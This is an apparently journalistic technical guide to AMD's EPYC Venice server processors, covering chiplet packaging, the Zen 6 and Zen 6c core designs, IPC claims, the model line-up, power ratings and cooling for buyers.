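4. On the compute chiplet, a deserializer works out where each bit begins and ends and puts the block back together.
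5. The block continues to the core that asked for it.

In 2.5D packaging, the dies sit side by side, almost touching, on top of a layer with much finer wiring. (It is called 2.5D because it falls between ordinary packaging and 3D packaging, in which one die sits on top of another.) The finer wiring makes room for 512 wires instead of 32. Each wire carries a single bit of the block over a very short distance, so there is little need to serialize and deserialize the data. The wires can run at a lower speed and still move more data in total.

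#### Bandwidth

Venice needs this additional capacity. With the fastest memory, a 256-core processor can read 1,638 GB/s, or 205 GB/s for each of its eight chiplets. Turin can read 614 GB/s, or 51 GB/s for each of twelve chiplets. Each Venice chiplet's link therefore has to carry four times as much data for all the chiplets to use the full memory bandwidth together. Turin's links could not do this without many more wires or a much higher speed.

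#### Energy

AMD claimed that the fine wiring between the dies of its 2022 Navi 31 graphics chip provided almost ten times the bandwidth of the links in its EPYC and Ryzen processors at the time, in the same space. It also claimed that the wiring used up to 80 percent less energy per bit. Venice's connections may perform differently, but these figures give an idea of the scale.

If an older link uses 2 picojoules per bit, moving 1,638 GB/s between the dies takes 26 W. With 80 percent less energy per bit, it takes about 5 W. The 21 W saved is 3.5 percent of the 600 W rating. The cores can make good use of that power, but the saving explains only a small part of the efficiency gain AMD claims for Venice.

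#### Delay

Skipping the serializer and deserializer saves a few nanoseconds on each trip between dies. A complete read from main memory takes around 100 nanoseconds in a server, much of it spent in the memory chips. The shorter delay should therefore help software that waits for memory less than the bandwidth helps software that moves large amounts of data.

#### Which variant AMD uses

AMD announced in November 2025 that Venice would use 2.5D packaging, according to ServeTheHome. The term is not very precise, since an AMD white paper on chiplets also applied it to the 2019 Ryzen and EPYC processors, which had ordinary wiring in the substrate. The evidence for a real change in Venice is that the dies on the chip shown at CES sat directly next to each other.

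There are three main ways to provide the fine wiring:

- A silicon interposer is a large, thin piece of silicon underneath all the dies. SemiAnalysis calls this approach quite expensive and describes a cheaper version from TSMC that replaces the silicon with layers of organic material.
- Fan-out packaging builds fine metal layers directly under the dies, without a large piece of silicon. Navi 31 uses this method. Chip Scale Review (2022) puts such designs in a separate category from the multi-chip modules that AMD used in its older processors.
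- A bridge is a small piece of silicon that sits only where two dies meet. AMD's MI200 accelerators have one, and Dick James of the analysis firm TechInsights compares it to EMIB, Intel's version of the same idea.

In January, ServeTheHome thought an interposer and fan-out packaging were both possible. Chips and Cheese compared Venice to Strix Halo, an AMD laptop processor that uses fan-out wiring, and to the MI250X, an MI200-series part that uses bridges. The launch reports by Tom's Hardware, StorageReview and xpu.pub do not specify which type of packaging Venice uses.

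An interposer is the least likely of the three. It would have to be larger than the roughly 2,000 mm² of dies on top of it, while a chip-printing machine can expose only about 860 mm² in one step. Manufacturers can join several exposures, but this costs more. Fan-out packaging or bridges would provide the same connections for less money. The choice makes no practical difference to someone specifying a server, as long as the bandwidth is the same.

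#### Why the chiplets had to grow

Fine wires work well only over short distances, so each compute chiplet needs to sit right next to an I/O die. Turin's package has up to sixteen chiplets around a single I/O die, too many for all of them to sit beside it. Venice has two long I/O dies in the centre, with room for four chiplets on each side. To fit 256 cores into eight places, AMD had to put 32 cores on each chiplet. AMD has not given this as its reason for using 32-core chiplets, but it fits the layout. If it is right, the faster connections account for part of the higher cost per core.

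According to xpu.pub, AMD plans to stack extra cache on the compute chiplets of its Venice-X models, raising the L3 cache of a 96-core processor to 1,152 MB. With eight standard chiplets, that is 144 MB each, three times the normal amount. In January, Chips and Cheese considered a possible 256-core version with 3 GB of cache, but AMD did not include one in its July plans.

### Drawbacks of the design

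Venice depends on one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes the compute chiplets and the I/O dies. Both kinds of compute chiplet need TSMC's N2 process. A chip design is specific to a manufacturer's process, so AMD would need years to redesign the chiplets before it could move production to Intel or Samsung. If TSMC has too little N2 capacity, AMD cannot substitute the older Turin chiplets, because they use a different package. Supply is therefore a risk for any buyer who needs many servers by a certain date.

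The package is also harder to make. Its fine wiring requires more precise placement than an ordinary substrate does, and a mistake late in the process can waste up to ten good dies. Each loss also costs more than it did with Turin because each compute chiplet has twice as many cores.

Although Venice's dies are packed closely together, the estimated areas suggest that the chip produces less heat per square millimetre than Turin on average. The 256-core model's 600 W over 2,026 mm² comes to 0.30 W/mm², compared with 0.35 W/mm² for Turin's 192-core model (500 W over 1,446 mm²). There are still hot spots, because the cores produce more heat than the I/O dies, and the cooler has to remove 100 W more from each socket.

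Traffic between chiplets still has to pass through an I/O die, as in Turin, and with two I/O dies it may also have to cross from one to the other. The same is true of traffic to main memory. If each I/O die controls half of the memory channels and a program spreads its data evenly over all of them, half of its memory reads have to make that crossing.

Larger chiplets can reduce traffic between chiplets. A 32-core virtual machine fits on one dense Venice chiplet but needs two dense or four standard chiplets on Turin. Operators can take advantage of this by assigning each virtual machine to a single chiplet. The standard Venice chiplet has only 12 cores, so a 16-core virtual machine needs two. On a high-frequency model, that virtual machine gets faster cores but more traffic between chiplets.

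## The Zen 6 core and its dense version

Zen 6 changes less than early reports suggested. It can start eight instructions per clock cycle, the same as Zen 5, but AMD enlarged the buffers so that fewer of those eight slots go unused. AMD also doubled some circuits for AI arithmetic and, in the dense version, doubled the L3 cache per core. By AMD's figures, a core completes about 20 percent more work per cycle in ordinary software.

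*Rzut okiem na najnowszą mikroarchitekturę AMD Zen 6/6C* (Wedelek, 2026) gives the longest list of sizes from AMD's November disclosure, and *AMD EPYC Venice 9006* (ServerNews, 2026) confirms the most important ones. Wedelek also says the I/O dies use a 3nm process, which contradicts AMD's slides, so some of the sizes that only Wedelek reports may be wrong too.

### A loop on its way through the core

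Suppose the online shop's software adds up the prices in a basket. Its loop has four instructions: load a price, add it to the total, check whether any items remain, and jump back to the start if they do.

The core fetches instructions long before it has the result of the check, so it has to predict whether the program will jump. After a wrong prediction, it discards the work it started in the meantime. If recovery takes 15 cycles, up to 120 instruction slots are wasted. Wedelek reports improved prediction tables, longer prediction queues and faster recovery, but doesn't say how many cycles recovery takes. The return address stack, which records where the program continues after a function call, grew from 52 to 64 entries. This helps software with deeply nested function calls. Like Zen 5, the core can predict two jumps per cycle.

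Next, the core decodes the instructions. Because x86 instructions vary in length, finding where each one begins and translating it into internal operations takes time and power. The core therefore stores the translations in an op cache and can skip the decoders on the second pass through the loop. According to ServerNews, the op cache grew from 6,000 to 6,750 instructions, and its maximum output rose from 12 to 18 per cycle. The next stage accepts only eight per cycle, but the higher output probably still helps because a jump can cut a read short, and because a faster supply refills the core sooner after a wrong prediction.

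Large programs, such as databases, don't fit in the op cache, so they depend more on the decoders. Zen 5 has two, each handling four instructions per cycle, but a single thread can use only one. In a comment under Wedelek's article, a reader claims that a single thread can use both in Zen 6. That would be a real improvement for large single-threaded programs, but a reader's comment is weak evidence.

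The core then dispatches up to eight instructions per cycle to the parts that execute them. It gives each result its own physical register, so the second price doesn't have to wait until the program has finished with the first. It also lists every instruction in the reorder buffer, so instructions can run in whatever order their data arrives and still complete in the original order. Wedelek gives 640 entries for this buffer, up from 448 in Zen 5, and 352 physical registers, up from 240.

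A larger reorder buffer lets the core keep working longer while it waits for data. A read from main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, or 400 cycles at 4 GHz. If the program dispatches three instructions per cycle, Zen 5's buffer fills after about 150 cycles and Zen 6's after about 210. Neither covers the whole wait, but Zen 6 gets further ahead in the program, so it may reach the next few loads and start them early, making several waits overlap.

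Dispatched instructions wait in schedulers until their inputs are ready. Zen 5's schedulers have 88 places for arithmetic and 56 for calculating memory addresses. Zen 6 has the same total of 144 places, but divides them among six schedulers of 24 each. Two take only arithmetic, and the other four take both kinds. Address calculations can now occupy up to 96 places and arithmetic up to 144, depending on what the program needs.

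The core still has six arithmetic units and can still perform four loads and two stores per cycle, but AMD lengthened the queues that track unfinished loads and stores. A full store queue can stop the core from dispatching more stores even when the reorder buffer has room.

| Part of the core | Zen 5 | Zen 6 | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return address stack | 52 entries | 64 entries | Wrong predictions in nested functions |
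| L1 instruction cache | 32 KB | 32 KB | Unchanged |
| Instruction fetch per cycle | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Unchanged |
| Op cache capacity | 6,000 instructions | 6,750 instructions | Repeated decoding |
| Op cache output per cycle | 12 | 18 | Gaps in the supply of instructions |
| Dispatch per cycle | 8 | 8 | Unchanged |
| Reorder buffer | 448 entries | 640 entries | Stalls during long waits for data |
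| Physical integer registers | 240 | 352 | Too few places for results |
| Integer schedulers | 88 arithmetic + 56 address | 48 arithmetic + 96 shared | One kind full while the other has room |
| Arithmetic units | 6 | 6 | Unchanged |
| Loads / stores per cycle | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 | Unchanged |
| Load queue | Fewer than 80 entries | 80 entries | Too many unfinished loads |
| Store queue | 104 entries | 128 entries | Too many unfinished stores |
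| L1 data cache | 48 KB | 48 KB | Unchanged |
| L2 cache | 1 MB | 1 MB | Unchanged |

The Zen 5 sizes for the return address stack, reorder buffer, registers, arithmetic scheduler and store queue are those that AMD published in 2024.

### What an earlier developer document had revealed

Some of this was public eleven months earlier. HotHardware's *AMD Reveals New Zen 6 Details In First Official Document* (2025) reported that on 17 December 2025 AMD posted a document for programmers about the performance counters of its upcoming processors. A performance counter is a circuit that counts events inside the core so that programmers can find out why a program runs slowly. A list of the events it can count therefore reveals a good deal about the core's design.

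The document includes counters for empty dispatch slots, for stalls further down the core and for slots that one thread loses because the core selected the other. Tom's Hardware's *AMD publishes first Zen 6 document detailing ground-up redesign* correctly concluded that two threads share eight dispatch slots. The November disclosure doesn't support its further claim that the eight slots indicate an all-new design, because AMD kept the width of Zen 5 and, as ServerNews puts it, concentrated on making better use of the existing units. An earlier TechSpot report was closer, citing Yuri Bubily, a developer of tuning software for AMD processors, who described Zen 6 as an evolution of Zen 5.

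HotHardware noticed six integer schedulers in the document and suggested that each might serve one of the six arithmetic units. AMD confirmed the number in November, though four of the six also handle addresses. HotHardware explains that a large scheduler is slow and power-hungry because it has to search many waiting instructions every cycle. Smaller schedulers avoid this, but the core has to distribute instructions well, or one scheduler fills up while another is underused.

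HotHardware's other two findings also proved correct. Zen 6 can calculate directly with 16-bit floating-point numbers, and it has a memory profiler that samples individual instructions and records how they interact with memory. The profiler helps determine whether a program is slow because it is waiting for memory.

### Two threads and eight slots

Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) fills slots that a single thread would leave empty. In a simplified example, the core gives all eight slots in a cycle to one of its two threads, and four cycles provide 32 slots.

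| | One thread alone | Two threads together |
|---|---|---|
| Program that waits: 8 instructions, then 3 cycles without any | 8 instructions | 16 instructions, 8 per thread |
| Busy program: 6 instructions ready in every cycle | 24 instructions | 24 instructions, 12 per thread |

The waiting program leaves three cycles free, and the second thread uses one of them, so the core does twice as much work and neither thread slows down. The busy program leaves no cycles free, so two copies have to take turns. Each runs at half speed, and the core does no more work than it would with one copy.

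Most server software falls somewhere in between. Suppose two threads together get 25 percent more done than one. Each then runs at 62.5 percent of its full speed, so a request that took 10 milliseconds takes 16, but the core completes 125 requests per second instead of 100. This helps an operator processing a long queue of jobs, but a customer who needs a single answer waits longer. AMD's *World’s Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic Era* recommends SMT for throughput, to use each core more fully when many agents run in parallel.

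SMT can also reduce the total. The two threads share the core's caches, so two programs that each constantly use 0.8 MB of data would fit in the 1 MB L2 cache separately but not together. Both would then fetch data from the slower L3 cache much more often. Earlier Zen cores split the reorder buffer evenly between two active threads. If Zen 6 does the same, each thread has 320 entries, compared with 224 in Zen 5, so sharing a core should slow each thread less.

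Tom's Hardware's report on the developer document suggested that competition for slots could hold back single-thread performance. This applies only when the core's second thread has work to do, since a thread running alone can use all eight slots. An operator with urgent jobs can therefore run one thread per core or turn SMT off. A cloud customer who rents a single thread usually can't do either, and that thread's speed depends partly on what runs on the other one.

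### Vector instructions and AI on the CPU

A vector instruction adds or multiplies many pairs of numbers at once, while an ordinary instruction handles one pair. AVX-512, the widest set of vector instructions on x86 processors, works on 512 bits at a time, enough for sixteen 32-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit numbers. AI models tolerate the lower precision of shorter formats quite well, so the choice of format matters a lot for their speed.

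| Format | Numbers per 512-bit instruction | Zen 5 | Zen 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit floating point) | 16 | Full arithmetic | Full arithmetic |
| BF16 (16-bit, wide range) | 32 | Supported | Unchanged |
| FP16 (16-bit, more precise than BF16) | 32 | Conversion to FP32 only | Full arithmetic |
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) | 64 | 2 execution pipes | 4 execution pipes |

On Zen 5, a program with FP16 data had to convert it to FP32 first and could then process only 16 numbers per instruction. Zen 6 processes 32 directly, so HotHardware expects up to twice the speed in AI models and some media and scientific software.

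The INT8 change affects the VNNI instructions, which multiply pairs of 8-bit numbers and add up the products. This is the main calculation in a neural network. For example, a shop's search engine may score how well a product matches a customer's query by representing both as lists of 8-bit numbers, multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results. One full-width VNNI instruction handles 64 pairs, so a core with four pipes instead of two can handle up to 256 pairs per cycle instead of 128.

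The core can't load new data at that rate. Four VNNI instructions need eight 64-byte inputs per cycle, but by Wedelek's figures the core can load only two, so the other six must already be in its registers. This works well when a program reuses the same numbers, as when it processes many requests in a batch, but badly when it uses each number only once.

A language model that writes a single answer is close to this second case. If the model has 8 billion parameters of one byte each, the processor has to read all 8 GB for each new token (a word or part of a word). At Venice's maximum memory bandwidth of 1,638 GB/s, it can do this at most 205 times per second, however fast its arithmetic is. For such a model, the extra memory channels matter more than the extra VNNI pipes, which are more useful for search, classification and other small models whose data stays in the caches.

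Programs that already use VNNI can use the two additional pipes without changes, but FP16 arithmetic requires software built for it. A buyer should check whether their AI library supports FP16 on Zen 6 before counting on that gain.

AMD also enlarged the three schedulers for vector and floating-point work from 32 entries each to at least 46, according to Wedelek. Other new instructions include one that multiplies matrices of single bits, an operation used in cryptography and error correction, and FRED, a new way to switch between an application and the operating system. ServerNews counts FRED among the additions that don't directly raise performance. AMD's architecture white paper lists ACE, an x86 extension for matrix multiplication, as future support.

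### What the dense core gives up

Zen 6c has the same internal design as Zen 6, including the eight-wide dispatch, two threads per core, vector instructions, and L1 and L2 caches. Software needs no changes to run on it. As with Zen 5c, the tighter layout lowers the clock speed.

The standard core runs at a much higher clock speed than the dense one. ServerNews reports that AMD raised the top speed of its fastest standard model, the EPYC 9686F, from the 5.0 GHz it first announced to 5.3 GHz. Almost all other models for the larger socket gained about 100 MHz. The 256-core model was at 4.1 GHz in July, so it is probably now at 4.2 GHz. A single thread should therefore run about a quarter faster on the 9686F than on the 256-core model, as long as it doesn't spend much time waiting for memory.

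Zen 6c also lacks support for 3D V-Cache, the stacked cache of the Venice-X models, which therefore need standard cores.

| | Zen 5 | Zen 5c | Zen 6 | Zen 6c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache per core | 1 MB | 1 MB | 1 MB | 1 MB |
| L3 cache per core | 4 MB | 2 MB | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| Cores that share one L3 cache | 8 | 16 | 12 | 32 |
| Size of that L3 cache | 32 MB | 32 MB | 48 MB | 128 MB |
| 3D V-Cache possible | Yes | No | Yes | No |

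The biggest change to the dense core is that it now has as much L3 cache as the standard one. Turin buyers who wanted the most cores had to accept half the cache per core, which made the dense models a poor choice for databases and other software that reuses a lot of data. Buyers who choose the dense core in Venice mainly give up clock speed.

All 32 cores on the dense chiplet share its full 128 MB of cache, according to Wedelek. The July picture of the chip didn't show whether the cache was split in two, but Wccftech's *AMD Zen 6 CPU Core ISA Revealed* (2025) had also indicated that all the cores share it. A single busy core can therefore use far more cache on a dense chiplet than on a standard one when the other cores use little, but it may have to share that space with up to 31 others. Each access may also take slightly longer because data has to travel further across a larger cache, though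 AMD's capacity figures don't show by how much.

### AMD's IPC figures and the October leak

AMD gave three figures for Zen 6's gain in IPC over Zen 5: about 20 percent in ordinary applications, about 31 percent in AI software and 27 percent on average. If the 27 percent is a simple weighted average, AI tests make up almost two thirds of the weight. The 20 percent figure is therefore a better guide for a buyer who runs databases and web servers.

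"IPC" may be a misleading name for what the AI tests measure. A program that uses new instructions can do the same work with fewer instructions overall, so counting instructions per cycle would understate the gain. The 31 percent makes more sense as an increase in work done per cycle.

AMD compared 16 active Zen 6c cores on one chiplet with 16 Zen 5 cores on two chiplets, rather than one core with another, according to Mike Clark, who leads the design of the Zen cores. Rißka, who reports Clark's explanation in *AMD Zen 6*, found this odd and suspects that companies depart from the usual method only when doing so gives them a larger number. He grants that a perfect comparison is hard, because the two generations differ in cores per chiplet and amount of cache.

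The arrangement probably favoured Zen 6c. With half of the chiplet's cores inactive and all of its L3 cache in use, each active core had 8 MB, compared with 4 MB for each Zen 5 core. AMD's 20 percent gain therefore combines the effects of a better core and twice the cache. In a fully loaded 256-core processor, each core has only 4 MB.

The test may still be a fair guide for owners of Turin's 192-core model, because moving to the 256-core Venice also doubles the cache per core.

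A leaked result from October gives a second, weaker indication. Someone ran Geekbench 7 on a 256-core EPYC 9996, and an enthusiast compared its single-thread score with that of his own Ryzen 7 9700X, a Zen 5 desktop processor, at the same clock speed. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5* uses this comparison to estimate a possible IPC gain of 24 percent but warns of many confounding factors. Other reports that week had put the gain at 15 percent.

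Cache is one of those factors, because a single thread on the EPYC could use up to 128 MB of L3, four times as much as the desktop chip has. But desktop memory usually responds faster than server memory, which would favour the Ryzen. The comparison also involves one result from an unknown tester. It suggests that AMD's 20 percent is realistic, but it isn't precise enough to correct that figure.

An earlier leak, covered in HotHardware's *AMD Zen 6 Leak*, put the target at only about 10 percent. AMD claimed 16 percent for Zen 5 on the desktop, and TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 5 Technical Deep Dive* notes that the execution engine and the decoding stage contributed more to that gain than fetch and branch prediction did. Zen 5 also widened dispatch. If AMD's figure for Zen 6 holds, Zen 6 achieved a slightly larger gain without making the core any wider.

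### Separating the core, the cache and the clock

AMD's figures allow a rough breakdown of the gain from Turin's 192-core model to Venice's 256-core model in ordinary software:

- More cores: 256 / 192 = 1.33
- More work per cycle, from the core and the cache together: 1.20
- Higher clock speed: 1.11 to 1.14, depending on whether the base or the maximum clock is the basis

The product of these factors is 1.77 to 1.82, which matches AMD's estimate of 1.8 times the performance for the whole processor. The close match is partly luck, because AMD measured the IPC gain against standard Zen 5 cores, and a fully loaded processor runs at neither its base nor its maximum clock. Still, the figures are consistent with each other, and the added cores account for the largest share of the gain. A single thread can't use those extra cores, so it would run about 1.33 to 1.36 times as fast.

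The split between core and cache is harder to estimate. A common rule of thumb is that doubling a cache reduces misses by about 29 percent. If a program spends a fifth of its time waiting for main memory, this cuts its running time by 6 percent, making it 1.06 times as fast. The core would then account for a factor of 1.13 (1.20 / 1.06). If a program's data already fits in Zen 5's cache, any gain at the same clock speed comes almost entirely from the core.

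Buyers with access to test machines can measure both effects with their own software. To isolate the core, they can set a standard Venice model and a standard Turin model to the same clock speed, fill one chiplet on each with copies of the program and compare the speed per copy. Both have 4 MB of L3 cache per core, so most of the remaining difference comes from the core, although Venice's faster memory may also contribute. To test the cache's effect, they can run 32 copies on a dense Venice chiplet and then 16, again at a fixed clock speed and with one copy per core. If each copy runs much faster with 16, the program depends heavily on its share of cache and memory bandwidth, and AMD's 20 percent is probably too optimistic for a fully loaded server.

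## Choosing a model: cores, clock speed, power, price and date

AMD has announced more than 30 Venice models for two sockets, by ServerNews' count in September 2026, and will add two more families in 2027. Six decisions narrow the list:

1. Job: Agents and virtual machines need many threads. A GPU host, or a database with a licence fee per core, needs fast cores.
2. Socket: Only SP7 has more than 128 cores or 16 memory channels. SP8 is for smaller and cheaper servers.
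3. Core type: Standard Zen 6 cores reach about 5 GHz, dense Zen 6c cores about 4 GHz.
4. Core count: The servers should handle the peak load with one of them out of service. Beyond that, extra cores waste money if the software charges for each one.
5. Power limit: The rack has to supply the power and remove the heat.
6. Date: SP7 servers are shipping now, and everything else follows in 2027.

A buyer who needs a server this winter should consider the date first, because it rules out SP8 and therefore every Venice model with fewer than 64 cores.

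### The four families

| Family | Cores | Largest L3 cache | Top clock speed | Memory channels | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9006 SP7 | 64 to 256 | 1,024 MB | 5.3 GHz | 16 | Since November 2026 |
| 9006 SP8 | 8 to 128 | 512 MB | 5 GHz | 8 | First half of 2027 |
| 9006X SP7 (Venice-X) | Up to 96 | 1,152 MB | 5.15 GHz | 16 | Second half of 2027 |
| 9006 LP (Verano) | Up to 72 | Not announced | 5 GHz | 24, for LPDDR5X | Second half of 2027 |

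Both SP7 and SP8 accept either core type, according to the server maker Giga Computing (2026), so the socket doesn't determine core speed. StorageReview describes SP8 as the option for companies that care more about performance per dollar spent on servers than about performance per rack. Some SP8 models meet the thermal requirements of telecom operators. The smallest, the eight-core 9016, suits storage servers, which move a lot of data but compute little.

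The 9006X is for simulation and other technical software that repeatedly uses the same large set of data. It has as much L3 cache as Genoa-X, AMD's last server processor with stacked cache, but each core can use more of it directly. Each chiplet should have 144 MB, up from 96 MB on Genoa-X, which probably explains the 50 percent increase in addressable cache per core reported by Mujtaba (2026) in *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch*. Microsoft plans to offer the chip in its Azure HXv2 instances.

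Verano is a GPU host for AMD's next generation of AI racks. It uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory developed for phones, on replaceable modules. Tom's Hardware and Mujtaba place it in the SP8 socket, but xpu.pub reports a different package. Either way, buyers can't count on upgrading an SP8 server to Verano, because a board with DDR5 slots can't take its memory.

Buyers who can wait longer could consider Florence, the Zen 7 generation, which AMD's July roadmap lists for 2028 in versions for SP7 and SP8. Because the socket names are the same, it may be possible to upgrade existing servers, but faster memory or a higher power limit could still require a new board.

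### Working out the chiplets from the L3 cache

AMD doesn't list the core type in its specifications, but a buyer can usually work it out. AMD can disable cores and keep the cache, so cache size is a better guide to the number of chiplets than core count.

The method is to divide the L3 cache by 128 MB (a dense chiplet with 32 cores) and by 48 MB (a standard one with 12), then check whether the cores fit:

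- The 9996 has 1,024 MB. Dividing by 128 gives eight dense chiplets, which supply exactly 256 cores. Dividing by 48 doesn't give a whole number.
- The 9176F has 192 MB, which is four standard chiplets. It has only 16 cores, so four of the twelve on each chiplet are active.
- The 9686F has 384 MB and 96 cores. These numbers fit eight standard chiplets, but also three dense ones. The clock speed settles it, since no dense model comes close to 5 GHz.

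The tables below apply this to the July specifications from Tom's Hardware. They don't include the slightly higher SP7 clock speeds that AMD gave in November.

| SP7 model | Cores | Base / maximum GHz | L3 cache | Power | Probable chiplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9996 | 256 | 2.55 / 4.1 | 1,024 MB | 600 W | 8 dense |
| 9966 | 192 | 2.9 / 4.0 | 768 MB | 600 W | 6 dense |
| 9846 | 168 | 2.85 / 3.7 | 768 MB | 500 W | 6 dense, 28 cores each |
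| 9756 | 128 | 3.15 / 4.0 | 512 MB | 500 W | 4 dense |
| 9656 | 96 | 3.05 / 3.7 | 512 MB | 400 W | 4 dense, 24 cores each |
| 9G76 | 96 | 3.4 / 4.8 | 384 MB | 500 W | 8 standard |
| 9686F | 96 | 3.4 / 5.0 | 384 MB | 500 W | 8 standard |
| 9556 | 64 | 2.75 / 4.3 | 384 MB | 300 W | 8 standard, 8 cores each |
| 9586F | 64 | 3.75 / 5.0 | 384 MB | 500 W | 8 standard, 8 cores each |

| SP8 model | Cores | Base / maximum GHz | L3 cache | Power | Probable chiplets |
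|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9746 | 128 | 2.9 / 4.0 | 512 MB | 400 W | 4 dense |
| 9736, 9736P | 128 | 2.7 / 3.7 | 256 MB | 360 W | 4 dense with half the cache |
| 9676F | 96 | 2.8 / 3.7 | 256 MB | 400 W | Unclear |
| 9646, 9646P | 96 | 2.8 / 3.7 | 256 MB | 300 W | 4 dense with half the cache, 24 cores each |
| 9576F | 64 | 3.55 / 5.0 | 384 MB | 400 W | 8 standard, 8 cores each |
| 9526, 9536P | 64 | 3.25 / 4.0 | 256 MB | 300 W | 2 dense |
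| 9476F | 48 | 3.65 / 5.0 | 192 MB | 330 W | 4 standard |
| 9456, 9456P | 48 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 256 MB | 265 W | 2 dense, 24 cores each |
| 9376F | 32 | 3.8 / 5.0 | 192 MB | 285 W | 4 standard, 8 cores each |
| 9356, 9356P | 32 | 3.6 / 4.5 | 192 MB | 250 W | 4 standard, 8 cores each |
| 9336 | 32 | 3.15 / 3.7 | 128 MB | 195 W | 1 dense |
| 9276F | 24 | 3.8 / 5.0 | 96 MB | 230 W | 2 standard |
| 9256 | 24 | 2.85 / 4.5 | 96 MB | 190 W | 2 standard |
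| 9176F | 16 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 192 MB | 200 W | 4 standard, 4 cores each |
| 9116 | 16 | 2.85 / 4.5 | 48 MB | 160 W | Unclear |
| 9016 | 8 | 3.05 / 4.8 | 48 MB | 130 W | 1 standard, 8 cores |

An F at the end of a name marks a high-frequency model, and a P marks one that works only in single-socket servers.

Models with the same number of cores can differ widely in power, cache and clock speed. The 9656 and the 9686F both have 96 cores, but the 9656 appears to use dense cores. It needs 100 W less and has a third more cache, while the 9686F's maximum clock is more than a third higher.

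#### Models that don't fit the rule

The 9736 has 128 cores but only 256 MB of cache. AMD's specification page for the 9736 gives the same figures, so this isn't a misprint. A complete dense chiplet has 32 cores and 128 MB of cache, so the simplest explanation is that the 9736 uses four of them with half the cache switched off on each. Software that depends on cache should run better on the 9746, which has the same number of cores and twice the cache, but a power rating 40 W higher.

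The 9116 has 16 cores and 48 MB of cache. One standard chiplet has too few cores, so AMD must use either two standard chiplets with reduced cache or one dense chiplet. The 9116's maximum clock speed of 4.5 GHz makes two standard chiplets more likely.

The entry for the 9676F looks like a mistake. The table gives it the same clock speeds and cache as the 9646, although it is a high-frequency model with a power rating 100 W higher. xpu.pub mentions a 400 W SP8 processor with a base clock of 3.1 GHz, which matches no row in the table and may be the real 9676F. It is safer to wait for AMD's final specification before choosing that model.

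#### Standard cores stop at 96

AMD's specifications suggest a limit of 96 standard cores, not the 128 that Tom's Hardware reported at the launch. Every 128-core model has either 512 or 256 MB of L3 cache, and neither is a multiple of 48 MB. No 128-core model exceeds 4 GHz in the July list.

The stacked-cache family also suggests that Venice models with standard cores stop at 96 cores. It requires standard cores, and its largest model has 96. AMD's brochure for the 9006 series compares the family's cache with that of the 9686F, another 96-core model. A buyer who wants 128 cores in one Venice processor should expect dense cores.

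### What Default CPU Power measures

For Venice, AMD replaced TDP with Default CPU Power, which the endnotes to its July slides define as the total power that the compute and I/O dies consume at a stated performance target. Many articles, including Tom's Hardware's launch report, label the new figures "TDP", but Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* gives the same numbers with the new label.

The two figures aren't interchangeable. AMD says both can be used to compare processors, and it divides by both in its own efficiency calculations, but it hasn't published a way to convert one into the other. The apparent 20 percent increase from the 9965 (500 W) to the 9996 (600 W) is therefore uncertain. The real increase would be 28 percent if the 9965 were rated at 470 W under the new definition, or 13 percent if it were rated at 530 W.

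Neither figure covers the rest of the server. Buyers can find out what a Venice server will add to their electricity bill by running their own software on it and measuring the power it draws at the wall.

### The 9996 and the elusive 9956

AMD's July endnotes also mention an EPYC 9956 with 256 cores and a Default CPU Power of 400 W, compared with 600 W for the 9996. AMD used the 9956 for some of its most favourable comparisons. The claim that Venice supports 1.7 times as many agents per watt as Turin is based on threads per watt. The 9956 has 512 threads, or 1.28 per watt, compared with 0.77 for Turin's 9965. With the 9996, the gain is only 11 percent.

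The 9956 is missing from the list of nine SP7 models, so it has no published clock speed or price. AMD's product page for the 9006 series gives the same comparison, but with 256 cores at 400 W in place of a model number. The 9956 could be a model for large cloud customers or one that AMD has yet to release. Buyers can't plan a purchase around it until AMD lists it.

We can roughly estimate how much speed a 400 W version would lose. If the I/O dies use 100 W in both models, the cores have 500 W in the 9996 and 300 W in the 9956. If the voltage can fall with the clock speed, power falls roughly with the cube of the speed, and the cores would keep 84 percent of their speed. Once the voltage reaches its minimum, power falls only in proportion to speed, and they would keep 60 percent. Under full load, the 9956 would therefore do between 10 percent less and 26 percent more work per watt than the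 9996. The better result is plausible, but AMD's thread count doesn't demonstrate it.

The lower rating also saves less power than it seems to, because the rest of the server draws power too. In the same endnotes, AMD models a rack of 192 Turin processors drawing 144 kW and a rack of 168 Venice 9956 processors drawing 137 kW. (AMD prints 144 processors for the second rack, but its total of 43,008 cores requires 168.) That is 750 W per Turin processor and 818 W per 9956, including each processor's share of memory, other parts and losses. The Venice rack still has 22 percent more cores per watt. Another rack of 256-core processors, modelled on Gigabyte hardware, comes to 1,400 W per processor, so the rest of the server can affect power use as much as the chip does.

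### Power settings and cooling

Processors of the same model vary slightly, so one may need more power than another to run at the same clock speed. EPYC firmware has two modes for handling this. With *performance determinism*, all processors of a model perform the same, but their power consumption varies. With *power determinism*, each processor may use power up to the full limit, so those that need less power for a given clock speed run faster.

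An operator who rents out virtual machines usually wants performance determinism, because customers expect the same speed on every server. Power determinism makes more sense for a single database server that should be as fast as possible. In July, AMD assumed performance determinism in its SPECrate estimate for the 9996 but used power determinism for its measurements with the Redis database and FFmpeg video software. A buyer who wants to reproduce a result needs to use the same setting.

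The operating system can also use an interface called CPPC to request more or less performance as the load changes. CPPC was active in those measurements. Venice gives administrators further control over power efficiency, according to WhatPSU's *AMD Unveils 6th Gen EPYC "Venice" Server Processors with Zen 6 Architecture*.

A processor's power rating largely determines how much cooling it needs. If air warms by 15 °C as it passes through a server, removing 1,000 W of heat takes about 55 litres of air per second. Two 300 W processors need 33 litres per second, two 500 W processors need 55, and two 9996s need 66, not counting the memory and other components.

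As a rule of thumb:

- Up to about 300 W per processor, ordinary air cooling works even in a flat server one rack unit (4.4 cm) high.
- At 400 to 500 W, air cooling usually needs a server two units high, with larger heat sinks and fans.
- At 600 W, air cooling is possible in a roomy server with cool intake air. Flat servers and those with several processors side by side generally need liquid cooling.

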